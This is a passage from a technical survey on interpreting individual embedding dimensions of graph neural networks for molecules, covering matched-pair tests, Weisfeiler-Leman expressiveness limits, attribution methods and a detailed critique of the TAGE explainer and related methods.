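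The threshold affects the description. With a threshold of 0.5, A responds at three atoms: the nitrogens of nitrobenzene and methyl nitrate and the central carbon of dimethyl carbonate. With a threshold of 1.5, only the methyl nitrate nitrogen is left, and A looks like a detector of nitrate esters. Real distributions rarely have such clear gaps, so trying several thresholds helps show whether the description still holds. Xuanyuan and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for each candidate description and kept the one that gave the best match. This gives each description its highest score over that range, so the scores need checking on fresh graphs.

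### Why the highest values mislead

Methyl nitrate ranks first by A, and nitrobenzene only ties with dimethyl carbonate for second. Xuanyuan and colleagues illustrate a dimension with the graph that contains its highest value, which would be methyl nitrate for A and benzoic acid for B. In benzoic acid, the ring carbon that holds the carboxyl group has three carbon neighbours, so B = 1 + 3 − 2 = 2. This picture would support the mistaken idea that B detects rings, although seven of the 18 atoms where B is 1 are in propane and octane, which have no rings.

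Atoms where A is zero are also informative, especially those that nearly respond. Before the ReLU, the carboxyl carbon of benzoic acid has a value of exactly 0 on A, so one more oxygen would make it respond. The ring carbons are at −2. A random sample of zeros would consist mostly of ring and chain carbons, which are of little use for locating A's boundary.

Studies of image networks have found the same problem in trained dimensions. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) generates a short description for each dimension. Its descriptions fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things. This is partly because a dataset can run out of examples. If it has only ten nitro compounds, the eleventh molecule on the list has to be something else. But *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes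 a network whose known bias was visible in the middle-scoring examples but not in the highest-scoring ones.

It also matters how often a dimension responds when the supposed property is absent. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), a dimension labeled "building, dome" responded to 90% of the images that fitted the label and to 78% of the others. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002), yet the label does little to predict when the dimension responds. With a threshold of 0.5, A responds three times across the six molecules, once to the only nitro group and twice to something else.

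### The first displays for molecules

Researchers have been showing the fragments that most activate a dimension for nearly as long as they have used GNNs on molecules. *Convolutional Networks on Graphs for Learning Molecular Fingerprints* (Duvenaud, Maclaurin et al., 2015) replaced the fixed rules of a chemical fingerprint with a trainable network. At every layer, the network divides a weight of 1 for each atom among the positions of the fingerprint, and the fingerprint is the sum of these contributions over all atoms and layers. Each contribution belongs to one atom at one layer, so a high value is easy to trace back to a fragment of the molecule.

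They trained the network to predict solubility, picked the dimensions that best predicted it, and displayed the molecular fragments that activated those dimensions most. The dimension most predictive of high solubility responded most to fragments with an OH group, which is known to help molecules dissolve in water. The one most predictive of low solubility responded most to repeated non-polar rings. They did the same for two toxicity datasets. In one, the most predictive dimension responded most to a sulphur atom attached to an aromatic ring. In the other, it responded most to fused aromatic rings, a well-known type of carcinogen.

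An earlier method searched a hand-made list of toxic substructures for the one that correlated best with a dimension. Duvenaud and colleagues did not need a list, so their display could show fragments nobody had thought to include. The results agree with textbook chemistry, which is encouraging, but they cover only the top fragments of a few highly predictive dimensions. On a dataset without nitrate esters or carbonates, the same display for A would show only nitro groups, which would also agree with textbook chemistry.

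Each atom's contributions across the dimensions sum to 1, so a fragment can score highly on one dimension simply because it matches the others poorly.

### Matched pairs for A

In a real dataset, molecules with a nitro group also tend to differ from other molecules in size, composition and how their atoms connect. A controlled comparison uses pairs of graphs that differ in the property of interest but match in everything else that could affect the dimension's value. Deleting the nitro group from a molecule would not produce such a pair, because it would also make the molecule smaller.

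For A, the best pairs are isomers, which are molecules made of the same atoms in a different arrangement. The two molecules in each row below also have the same skeleton, meaning that their graphs are identical if we ignore the elements and bond types. They therefore have the same number of atoms, the same count of each element and the same list of degrees.

| With a nitro group | A | Without a nitro group | A |
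|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrobenzene | 1 | Nicotinic acid | 0 |
| 1-Nitropropane | 1 | Isopropyl nitrite | 1 |
| 2-Nitroethanol | 1 | Ethyl nitrate | 2 |

Nicotinic acid, a form of vitamin B3, is nitrobenzene with the nitrogen and one ring carbon swapped. Its nitrogen has no oxygen neighbours and its carboxyl carbon has two, so A is 0 at both atoms. Someone who compared only these two molecules would conclude that A detects nitro groups and would see no flaw in the comparison.

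The other two pairs contradict it. Isopropyl nitrite has no nitro group, but its nitrogen sits between two oxygens in a chain, which gives the same count, 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. The nitrogen of ethyl nitrate has three oxygen neighbours and scores higher than the nitro compound. Averaged over the three pairs, having a nitro group makes no difference to A.

A fourth pair tests the better description, that A counts oxygen neighbours. Dimethyl carbonate and methyl glycolate have the same atoms and skeleton, and neither contains nitrogen. The central carbon has three oxygen neighbours in dimethyl carbonate, where A is 1, and two in methyl glycolate, where A is 0. The choice of pairs matters more than their number here, since a hundred pairs like the first would have led to the same mistake. The near misses among the real molecules are a good source of ideas for what to vary.

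### Matched pairs for B

A ring is harder to isolate. In a connected graph with $n$ nodes and $E$ edges, the number of independent rings is $r = E - n + 1$. The degrees add up to $2E$, so two connected graphs with the same size and the same degrees have the same number of independent rings. This means that a connected molecule's only ring can't be removed without changing the number of atoms or their degrees.

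The obvious compromise is to match only the number of atoms, and for B it gives exactly the wrong answer. In a connected molecule of two or more carbons, B at each atom is its degree minus 1, so the sum is

$$\sum_v B(v) = \sum_v (\deg v - 1) = 2E - n = n - 2 + 2r$$

For a fixed number of carbons, sum-pooled B therefore rises by 2 with each ring. It is 4 for hexane and 6 for cyclohexane. A researcher who compared thousands of hydrocarbons with the same number of carbons would find that B correlates perfectly with the number of rings, even though it counts bonds.

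Matching the degrees as well requires a graph in two pieces. With octane's carbons numbered 1 to 8 along the chain, removing the bonds 1–2 and 7–8 and adding the bonds 1–8 and 2–7 produces a ring of six carbons (cyclohexane) and a separate pair (ethane). This operation, called an edge swap, leaves every node's degree unchanged and works equally well on social networks.

| Without a ring | Bonds | B, sum | With a ring | Bonds | B, sum |
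|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexane | 5 | 4 | Cyclohexane | 6 | 6 |
| Decane | 9 | 8 | Butylcyclohexane | 10 | 10 |
| Octane | 7 | 6 | Cyclohexane and ethane | 7 | 6 |

B responds to local branching, and the ring makes no difference once the degrees match. The same pattern holds at individual atoms, where B is 1 at every carbon of cyclohexane and 3 at the central carbon of neopentane, a molecule with no rings. That central carbon has four carbon neighbours.

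A trained network may behave oddly on graphs unlike its training data, and a molecule in two pieces could be such a graph. It helps to make the same swap inside larger graphs and to search the dataset for pairs that already differ by that swap. If the dimension responds differently to real and constructed pairs, the constructed graphs may be too unlike the training data.

### What message passing cannot detect

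More layers would separate octane from cyclohexane and ethane, but some pairs of graphs produce the same output in every message-passing network, whatever its depth and weights. We can find these pairs with the Weisfeiler-Leman test, a 1960s procedure for checking whether two graphs might be identical.

The test starts by giving nodes with the same features the same colour. In each round, every node gets a new colour based on its old colour and the collection of its neighbours' colours. If the two graphs ever differ in how many nodes have each colour, they are different graphs. A message-passing layer uses the same information as one round, so nodes that share a colour after $L$ rounds have the same vector after $L$ layers. Xu and colleagues proved that if such a network gives two whole graphs different embeddings, the test can also tell them apart.

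We can also see the limit by unfolding the graph into a tree, with the node at the root, its neighbours below it, their neighbours below them, and so on, allowing steps back to the previous node. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026) state in *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* that an $L$-layer network gives a node the same result on the graph as on its tree of depth $L$. Cycles become separate paths in the tree, so the network's result cannot depend on whether two branches lead back to the same node.

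Suppose all nodes have the same features. In both a triangle and a hexagon, every node has two neighbours, so the tree for any node has 1, 2, 4, 8 nodes at successive levels. Every dimension therefore has the same value at every node of both graphs, and mean or maximum pooling gives both graphs the same value. Sum pooling gives the hexagon twice the triangle's value because the hexagon has twice as many nodes. One edge swap turns two separate triangles into a hexagon, and the sum stays the same, so no dimension of such a network can distinguish cyclohexane from two molecules of cyclopropane.

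Connected molecules can also be indistinguishable. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (Sato, 2020) gives the example of decalin, two six-carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl, two five-carbon rings with a bond between them. Both are C₁₀H₁₈. The first round of the test separates the two carbons of degree 3 from the eight of degree 2. The second splits those eight into four that are next to a degree-3 carbon and four that are not. Later rounds change nothing, so both molecules end with groups of 2, 4 and 4 carbons. B is 12 for both. If a dimension detects six-membered rings, its value should differ between these two molecules, so they make a convenient test pair.

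A could become a proper nitro detector with better weights and one more layer, but the limit means that B can't become a general ring detector without different inputs. *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (Chen, 2020) showed that message-passing networks can count star-shaped patterns, in which a central node has certain neighbours, such as a nitrogen with two oxygens. A second layer could check that neither oxygen has another neighbour and that the nitrogen's third neighbour is not an oxygen, which would exclude the nitrite and the nitrate. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists other properties that message passing cannot decide, including the length of the shortest cycle, the total number of cycles and the diameter.

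### What a "ring detector" may be detecting

These limits seldom prevent a network from telling real graphs apart. *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (2022) ran the test on 11 common datasets, and in 10 of them a single round was enough to identify more than 94% of the graphs. But a network can distinguish molecules with rings from those without and still have no dimension that responds to rings, because it can use other properties of the molecules to tell them apart.

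The "carbon ring detector" that Xuanyuan and colleagues found in MUTAG may be an example of this. Their vocabulary for describing dimensions covered elements, neighbours and degrees but had no term for a ring, so the name came from looking at the highlighted atoms. MUTAG consists of aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds, in which carbons with two or three carbon neighbours are usually part of a ring, so a dimension like B would highlight the rings in nearly every molecule. Branching nodes also indicate the length of a cycle in the CONJUNCTION graphs of Pertl and colleagues. Unless the inputs contain information about rings, "responds to carbons with at least two carbon neighbours" is a safer description than "detects rings".

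### Inputs that lift the limit

The input to Duvenaud and colleagues' network included whether each atom is aromatic and whether each bond is part of a ring, so its ring-sensitive dimensions could really respond to rings, but they could also be little more than copies of an input. Bond types alone help a network detect the ring in benzene, whose bonds have their own type, but not the ring in cyclohexane, whose bonds are single like octane's.

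Graphs without chemical labels can use more general inputs. *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a review that also covers ordinary GNNs, lists counts of small substructures, distances between nodes, and encodings based on the graph's spectrum (the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix that describes its edges). *Recipe for a General, Powerful, Scalable Graph Transformer* (2022) points out that a message-passing network can't learn such an encoding from the graph's structure alone, so these inputs have to be supplied to the network.

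Each input makes different structures detectable. Substructure counts are the easiest to interpret, but someone has to choose the substructures first. *Edge-Girth as a Structural Edge Feature for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tested cycle counts on ZINC-12k, a benchmark of drug-like molecules, whose rings mostly have five or six atoms. Counts of cycles with up to four nodes did no better than no structural input. Counts up to length eight did as well as the paper's own edge feature, which does not require choosing a length and cut the error to a third of that of the closest comparable network. Spectral information lets a network count cycles of up to seven nodes, according to *Homomorphism Expressivity of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks* (2025). To tell decalin from bicyclopentyl, *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) uses the share of shortest paths that run through each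 bond. This share is very high for the bond between bicyclopentyl's two rings, and decalin has no equivalent bond.

Random numbers can also work, as *Random Probing for Structural Self-Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) shows. Give every node a random value $z_i$ of +1 or −1 and pass the values along the edges $k$ times. With $M$ as the matrix that has a 1 for each edge and 0 elsewhere, the average over many draws is

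$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_i\,(M^k z)_i\big] = (M^k)_{ii}$$

which is the number of $k$-step walks that start and end at node $i$. The contributions from other nodes cancel out. For $k = 3$, the result is 2 at a node of a triangle, which can be walked around in two directions, and 0 at a node of a hexagon. The values of a dimension in such a network vary from draw to draw, so a comparison between two graphs needs averages over many draws.

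If the network uses any of these inputs, building a matched pair by edge swap also requires recomputing the ring labels, counts or encodings for the new graph. Otherwise, the network would receive octane's labels for cyclohexane and ethane, and a dimension that responds to rings would appear not to.

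## Finding the part of a graph that drives one dimension

When a dimension responds to a molecule, the next step is to find the atoms and bonds responsible for its value. Most tools for this are meant to explain predictions, but many also work directly on a dimension. The other option is TAGE (Xie et al., 2022), an explainer that takes the choice of dimensions as an input.

### Treating the dimension as the output

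Suppose each bond $e$ has a mask value $m_e$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the messages passing along it. With all masks at 1 the network runs as usual, and a mask of 0 removes the bond. At the nitrogen of nitrobenzene, A becomes

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + m_1 + m_2 - 2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(m_1 + m_2 - 1)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ belong to the two bonds between nitrogen and oxygen. The other seven bonds do not appear in the formula, so they have no effect on A.

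The simplest score for a bond is the drop in A when its mask goes to 0. The gradient $\partial A/\partial m_e$ gives the effect of a very small change instead. Integrated gradients, a third method, raises all the masks together from 0 to 1 and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_e = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A}{\partial m_e}(\alpha, \ldots, \alpha)\, d\alpha$$

For nitrobenzene, A equals ReLU(2α − 1) along this path. A stays at 0 until α reaches 1/2. Above that, the gradient for each of the two bonds is 1, so each bond gets a score of 1/2. The scores always add up to the difference between the value with all bonds and the value with none.

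| Molecule | Bonds that matter | A | Drop if one is removed | Gradient, each | Integrated gradient, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrobenzene | 2 N–O | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Methyl nitrate | 3 N–O | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Dimethyl carbonate | 3 C–O | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

All three methods pick out the right bonds, but their scores are safer for ranking bonds within one molecule than for comparing molecules. For example, integrated gradients score a bond in dimethyl carbonate lower than one in nitrobenzene, although removing either bond brings A to 0.

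Bond scores also leave out the atom where the bonds meet. The nitrogen itself contributes 1 to A, and no bond carries that contribution. Scaling the atoms' features from 0 to 1 while leaving the bonds alone captures it. For nitrobenzene, A is then ReLU(3α − 2), and the nitrogen and both oxygens score 1/3 each. In dimethyl carbonate, the three oxygens score 1/3 each and the central carbon scores 0. Together, these results show that a nitrogen counts as much towards A as one more oxygen neighbour, which bond scores could not show.

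The documentation of GSNN, a software package for graph models, describes integrated gradients for edges or nodes that start from an all-zero input and target one chosen position in the output. Another GSNN explainer divides the difference between two inputs among the edges of a graph they share. That suits matched pairs with the same skeleton, such as nitrobenzene and nicotinic acid. Their difference on A is 1, and each of the two bonds to oxygen gets 1/2. Both molecules have those bonds, but the atom where the bonds meet differs, so the edge scores show where the difference is but not what it is.

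A learned mask is a fourth option. GNNExplainer, a method from 2019, adjusts the masks of one graph by gradient descent until a small part of the graph reproduces the network's output. For A on nitrobenzene, a suitable quantity to minimise is

$$(A(m) - 1)^2 + 0.05 \sum_e m_e$$

The first term keeps A near its original value of 1, and the second removes bonds that aren't needed for that. At the minimum, both N–O masks are 0.99 and the other seven are 0. But if every mask starts at 0.5, A and its gradient are both 0, so the second term shrinks all the masks and the explanation ends up empty. Starting the masks near 1 avoids this.

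*Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, the explanation guide for the widely used GNN library PyG, covers all the software needed for this. A short wrapper makes the network return only dimension $k$, and the explainer then treats the wrapped network as a regression model with a raw numerical output. The library includes GNNExplainer, integrated gradients and PGExplainer. PGExplainer trains a small network to score the edges of any graph. It scores only edges and raises an error if the user requests node scores, so it would miss the nitrogen's own contribution to A.

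These methods reveal little when the dimension is 0. In benzoic acid, removing any bond leaves A unchanged. If you explain the value before the ReLU instead, both of the carboxyl carbon's C–O bonds get a gradient of 1, which identifies the carboxyl group as the part that nearly activates the dimension.

### An explainer with the dimensions as an input

Xie and colleagues use two explainers. A downstream explainer finds the embedding dimensions that matter for one prediction. An embedding explainer, which needs training only once, then finds the edges that matter for those dimensions.

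The downstream explainer involves no training. It takes the probability of the most likely class, computes its gradient with respect to each embedding dimension, normalises the result and sets negative entries to 0:

$$g = \frac{\partial \max_c D(z)_c}{\partial z}, \qquad p = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{norm}(g))$$

Here $z$ is the embedding, $D$ is the downstream model and $p$ is the condition vector. Suppose a model predicts that a molecule causes mutations with probability sigmoid(3A − 1.5), which is 0.82 for nitrobenzene. This probability rises with A and does not depend on B, so the condition vector is (1, 0) if normalising means dividing by the vector's length. A downstream model that uses only one dimension would therefore produce a one-hot condition vector.

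For benzoic acid, the most likely class is "not mutagenic", and the probability of that class falls as A rises. The ReLU sets this negative gradient to zero, so the condition vector is (0, 0). This design can therefore identify structures whose presence supports a prediction, but not structures whose absence does.

The embedding explainer gives each edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ a score

$$w_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i; z_j] \otimes \sigma(f(p))\big)$$

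The square brackets join the two node embeddings into one list of $2d$ numbers, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. A learned linear map $f$ turns the condition vector into a list of the same length, and the activation function $\sigma$ turns that list into a gate. The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies the two lists position by position, and a small neural network (MLP) turns the product into a score. For node-level embeddings, the bracketed list also includes the embedding of the node being explained, because an edge can matter for one node but not another.

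To explain dimension $k$ correctly, the gate may have to let other dimensions through as well. On nitrobenzene, for example, it needs B to explain A. The nitrogen's embedding is (1, 0), an oxygen's is (0, 0) and a ring carbon's is (0, 1). If the gate blocked B, an oxygen and a ring carbon would look the same, so the scorer would receive the same four numbers for an N–O bond and for the bond between nitrogen and the ring. It would have to give both bonds the same score, although only the N–O bond affects A.

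The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation for dimension $k$ has anything to do with dimension $k$. That depends on training.

### Training with random condition vectors

There may be no downstream models at training time, so Xie and colleagues drew condition vectors at random. They found that the gradients of downstream models roughly follow a Laplace distribution, in which most values are close to 0 and a few are large, and used the same distribution for the random vectors. They set its scale to 0.2 for molecules and 0.1 for a protein network.

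Given a random $p$, the explainer chooses a subgraph of each training graph, and the frozen GNN computes the subgraph's embedding $z'$. The goal is for $z'$ to share as much information as possible with the full graph's embedding $z$ on the dimensions that $p$ emphasises. Nobody can compute this shared information exactly, so the training loss uses a contrastive stand-in: a graph should match its own subgraph better than it matches the subgraphs of other graphs. The score of a pair is

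$$s(z, z') = (p \otimes z)^\top (p \otimes z') = \sum_k p_k^2\, z_k z'_k$$

For a batch of $N$ graphs, the loss in its standard form is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \sigma\big(s(z_i, z'_i)\big) - \frac{1}{N^2 - N}\sum_{i \ne j} \log\Big(1 - \sigma\big(s(z_i, z'_j)\big)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is now the sigmoid function. The first sum falls as matched scores rise, and the second falls as mismatched scores drop.

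The paper prints this loss without the two minus signs but still has the explainer minimise it. As printed, the loss would train the explainer to choose subgraphs that do not resemble their own graphs. The first author's dissertation, *Towards Self-Supervised Learning and Explaining of Deep Models* (Xie, 2023), repeats the formula, but a later chapter gives the same estimator with the minus signs for a different problem. The missing signs are probably a misprint, and anyone reusing the method should check the formula against the released code. The alternative loss, InfoNCE, is printed with the correct sign, but Xie and colleagues used it only for their e-commerce data.

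A further penalty keeps the explanation small by adding 0.05 times the score of each edge, plus an entropy term with a much smaller weight of 0.002. Entropy penalties are usually largest at 0.5, which pushes scores towards 0 or 1. The printed version has another sign error, which makes the term zero at 0.5 and slightly favours a score of 0.8 over 0.2. With such a small weight, the error would hardly change the result.

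### What a one-hot condition vector means

For a one-hot vector with its 1 at dimension $k$, every term of the pair score disappears except one:

$$s(z, z') = z_k z'_k$$

The score of a graph and its subgraph is the product of their values on that dimension. When the two values have the same sign, the score grows with the magnitude of the subgraph's value, so it does not peak where the values are equal.

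For nitrobenzene, B is 6 and A is 1, so the sum-pooled rotated dimension B′ = (B − A)/√2 is 3.54. Removing one N–O bond brings A to 0 and leaves B at 6, which raises B′ to 4.24. The pair score for the whole molecule is 3.54 × 3.54 = 12.5, and without that bond it is 3.54 × 4.24 = 15. TAGE's matched score therefore favours leaving out a bond that helped determine the value, whereas a mask trained to reproduce 3.54 would keep it.

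When every neighbour can only add to a dimension's value, as with A, removing bonds never raises that value. If no other molecule in the batch has a positive A, keeping the two N–O bonds of nitrobenzene lowers the loss by 0.38 and adds 0.10 to the size penalty. Keeping any of the other seven bonds would add 0.05 each to the penalty without lowering the loss, so the best explanation correctly keeps only the N–O bonds.

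With other responding molecules in the batch, the second sum changes the outcome. Suppose the batch is the six molecules of the running example, with sum-pooled A values of 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and 0. Apart from a common factor of 1/6 and the size penalty, the choice of subgraph contributes the following to the loss:

| Bonds to oxygen kept | A of subgraph | Matched pair | Mismatched pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
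| Nitrobenzene: both | 1 | 0.313 | 1.104 | 1.417 |
| Nitrobenzene: none | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Methyl nitrate: all three | 2 | 0.018 | 1.267 | 1.285 |
| Methyl nitrate: two | 1 | 0.127 | 0.941 | 1.068 |
| Methyl nitrate: none | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |

The loss for nitrobenzene is lowest when the explanation leaves out the nitro group, and for methyl nitrate when it includes only two of the three oxygens. A subgraph of nitrobenzene with a high value matches nitrobenzene, but it matches methyl nitrate even better. The contrastive loss favours parts that set a graph apart from the rest of the batch, which are not always the parts that produced its value. This should matter little with TAGE's batches of 256 molecules and a dimension that rarely responds, but it could matter a lot with a dimension that responds to most molecules, such as B.

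If $z_k$ is 0, the matched score is 0 for every subgraph, so the explainer cannot raise it by keeping any part of the graph. This fits Xie and colleagues' choice to picture only dimensions with large values.

### One-hot vectors are unlike the training vectors

All of this assumes the explainer has learned to minimise the loss for one-hot vectors, but its training vectors are quite different. An entry drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 0.2 exceeds 1 in absolute value with probability $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. With the scale of 0.1 used for the protein network, this happens about once in 22,000 draws.

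Even a vector with one large entry is seldom close to one-hot. In a 128-dimensional embedding, the squares of the other 127 entries add up to about 10 on average. Since the pair score uses squared entries, a dimension with an entry of 1 would have only 9% of the total weight, compared with 100% in a one-hot vector.

About half the entries of a random vector are also negative, while the condition vectors used in practice have no negative entries. The loss squares the entries, so it is the same for $p$ and $-p$, but the gate's output differs. The explainer therefore has to learn from examples that the sign is irrelevant.

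The gate may still respond sensibly to a one-hot vector even if it was not trained on any, since neural networks can work well on new kinds of input. One simple check is to replace the 1 with 0.5 or 2. This multiplies every pair score by the same number, so the order of the edges should stay much the same. If the order changes a lot, the explanation probably depends on how the gate behaves outside its training range. Including one-hot vectors in the training mix would address this more directly.

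### How well TAGE explains predictions

Xie and colleagues tested TAGE on downstream predictions. They first trained a five-layer GIN on 2 million unlabelled molecules, froze it, and trained a small model on its embeddings for each task. They scored the explanations by fidelity, the average drop in the probability of a class after removing the part that the explanation names:

$$\mathrm{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[F(G_i)_{c_i} - F(G_i^{\,1-m_i})_{c_i}\Big]$$

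Here $F$ is the GNN together with the downstream model, $c_i$ is the class of interest for graph $G_i$, and $G_i^{\,1-m_i}$ is the graph without its important nodes, which the mask $m_i$ marks. An explanation that names the whole graph would usually have high fidelity and be useless, so they compare methods at equal sparsity:

$$\mathrm{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{|m_i|}{|V_i|}$$

where $|V_i|$ is the number of nodes. The printed formula lacks the "1 −", but the paper treats higher sparsity as better, which only makes sense with it.

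The comparison with PGExplainer covered four molecular tasks: blocking the enzyme BACE-1, activity against HIV, crossing the blood-brain barrier (BBBP) and side effects (SIDER).

| Task | PGExplainer, trained for this task | PGExplainer, trained for another task | TAGE | TAGE, trained on the task's molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE | 0.252 | −0.151 to 0.026 | 0.378 | 0.402 |
| HIV | 0.473 | −0.060 to 0.013 | 0.595 | 0.541 |
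| BBBP | 0.182 | −0.252 to 0.001 | 0.193 | 0.202 |
| SIDER | 0.444 | −0.009 to 0.012 | 0.521 | 0.516 |

TAGE did better on every task without being trained for any of them. It normally trained on the 2 million unlabelled molecules and PGExplainer on the much smaller task datasets, so the last column compares them when both trained on the same molecules. TAGE still did better. Xie and colleagues think this is because quite different embeddings can lead to the same prediction, so matching embeddings gives an explainer more to learn from than matching predictions.

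The size of the lead is less certain. Explanation quality varied widely between molecules, with standard deviations from 0.16 to 0.40, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. For each method and dataset, it uses only the class with the higher fidelity, because PGExplainer often worked for one class and failed for the other. In a separate comparison on BACE, the lead over PGExplainer was 0.08 at a sparsity of 0.90 and 0.015 at 0.75.

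On the e-commerce data, TAGE scored 0.652 when explaining predictions about sellers. PGExplainer scored 0.325 when trained for that task and 0.547 when trained to explain predictions about buyers. An explainer trained for the right task should do at least as well as one trained for the wrong task, so these experiments may understate how well PGExplainer can perform.

The comparison with untrained methods matters more to someone choosing between TAGE and the direct route. Xie and colleagues included two of these methods, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, in their experiments, but they say only that TAGE is better than the other trained explainers. They also did not compare one-hot explanations with gradients of the same dimension.

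The gain in speed is clear. On the protein network, which has 121 prediction tasks, they measured these times on a single V100 GPU:

| Method | Training | Explaining one task | Estimate for 121 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | none beforehand | 20,040 s | 28 days |
| PGExplainer | 7,117 s per task | 427 s | 10.7 days |
| TAGE | 1,405 s once | 583 s | 0.83 days |

At that rate, TAGE would take about 21 hours to explain 128 dimensions. The saving comes from training once, so it doesn't apply to simple gradients, which need no training.

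### The pictures of single dimensions

The evidence on single dimensions consists of pictures. For BACE, HIV and SIDER, Xie and colleagues gave the explainer one-hot condition vectors for two dimensions and coloured the 10% of bonds with the highest scores in each molecule. The coloured parts differed between the two dimensions, and they conclude from this that dimensions correspond to different substructures and that TAGE can explain them without a task.

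The first conclusion needs many more molecules, including some without the substructure. Xie and colleagues do not name a substructure for any dimension. They do compare some coloured parts, including a ring called 2-imidazoline, with published research on BACE-1 inhibitors, but those parts come from explanations of the BACE prediction.

The 10% rule also fixes the size of the coloured part in advance. BACE molecules have 37 bonds on average, so about four are coloured whatever the dimension responds to. Nitrobenzene has nine bonds, so at most one would be coloured. A depends on two bonds and B on six, so neither explanation would be complete. Bonds would be coloured even for a dimension with a value of 0.

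Xie gives a fidelity score for each BACE picture. The scores are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.63 for one dimension on three molecules, and 0.82, 0.62 and 0.37 for the other. They measure the drop in the BACE prediction and, according to the caption, are only for reference. Xie did not measure the corresponding drop in the dimension itself in any of the experiments.

Task fidelity can even favour the wrong explanation of a dimension. Suppose a downstream model scores molecules as 3A, and two explainers are used to explain B on nitrobenzene. One correctly selects the six ring bonds. Removing them leaves A at 1 and the model's score at 3, so this explanation has a fidelity of 0. The other selects the N–O bonds, which have no effect on B. Removing those lowers the model's score from 3 to 0, so the wrong explanation looks perfect. The fidelity of 0.02 could therefore mean that TAGE chose the wrong bonds,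 or that the BACE model hardly uses that dimension. Removing the coloured bonds and measuring the dimension again would show whether TAGE chose the wrong bonds.

For a handful of dimensions, removal and gradients are better to start with because they measure effects on the dimension itself and need no training. TAGE is more useful for explaining many downstream predictions from one embedding, the task Xie and colleagues tested it on.

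### Why matching embeddings can mislead

TAGE compares a graph's embedding with that of its subgraph, and more recent work has found problems with this comparison. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paradigm Shift of GNN Explainer from Label Space to Prototypical Representation Space*, start from the same idea as Xie and colleagues, that a predicted label contains too little structural information to train an explainer well. They describe their move from labels to embeddings as the first, although TAGE trained on embeddings in 2022, and they do not include TAGE in their experiments.

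They see two problems with matching embeddings directly. An embedding reflects both the parts of a graph that determine the prediction and parts that merely occur alongside them, so an explainer that tries to reproduce the whole embedding may keep the wrong parts. A subgraph is also smaller and more fragmented than the graphs the network trained on, so its embedding may lie far from theirs, in a region where similarity means little.

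Their method, IDEA, handles the two problems in separate stages. It first splits each node's embedding into two parts, each chosen from its own short list of learned vectors. Training pushes the prediction from the first part towards guesswork and the prediction from the second towards the network's original prediction. The second list then contains typical patterns behind the predictions, which Yin and colleagues call prototypes. In the second stage, IDEA removes the uninformative part from the full graph's embedding, describes both the graph and its subgraph by their distances to the prototypes, and trains the explainer to make the two descriptions match.

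The tests used four molecular datasets and one artificial one, with edges marked in advance as the correct explanation. The score is the chance that an explainer ranks a random marked edge above a random unmarked one. Direct matching averaged 0.712, PGExplainer 0.800 and IDEA 0.886. Most of the gap between direct matching and PGExplainer comes from one dataset, Alkane-Carbonyl, where direct matching scored 0.356, worse than chance. On the other four, direct matching averaged 0.800 and PGExplainer 0.814. Direct matching is therefore often adequate but sometimes fails badly, and the failure is hard to notice when the correct edges are unknown.

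A one-hot condition vector should reduce the first problem because it removes the other dimensions from the comparison. It doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar subgraphs, which also affects bond removal and learned masks. IDEA needs a prediction to identify which part of an embedding is informative, so it can't explain an embedding without a task. The dimension's value could replace the prediction, but Yin and colleagues didn't try this.

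### The case for explaining the whole embedding

In *TACENR*, Papanikou and Pitoura (2026) object to explaining dimensions one at a time. A node's embedding reflects the node's own features, its role in the network and its closeness to other nodes. They argue that single-dimension methods, which they say include TAGE, usually cover only one of these and so miss much of what the embedding contains.

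TACENR instead explains a node's position relative to other nodes. It picks the nodes whose embeddings are most and least similar to the explained node's, then fits a linear regression that predicts the similarity from interpretable features, such as a node's attributes, its degree, the number of triangles it belongs to and its closeness to the explained node. The features with the largest weights form the explanation. The printed formula uses the explained node's attributes and structural features, but these would be the same in every comparison. The method presumably uses the other node's, or the difference between the two.

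The similarity is a cosine with a weight $w_k$ for each dimension:

$$\mathrm{sim}(z, z') = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k z'_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k z_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k w_k z_k'^2}}$$

Without a downstream task, $w_k$ is the variance of dimension $k$ across all nodes. The weights resemble TAGE's condition vector, but they cannot single out one dimension. With a weight of 1 for dimension $k$ and 0 for the others, the formula reduces to $z_k z'_k / (|z_k||z'_k|)$, which is 1 if the two values have the same sign and −1 if they don't. The result doesn't depend on the size of the values, and for a dimension that is never negative it is either 1 or undefined.

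When Papanikou and Pitoura added the shortest-path distance between nodes as a feature on the Cora citation network, it was among the most influential features in the explanations for all five embedding methods they tested, three of them GNNs. Choosing the comparison nodes with variance weights reduced the regression's squared error from 0.073 to 0.066 for a GCN, but hardly changed it for GraphSAGE, a GNN that samples neighbours.

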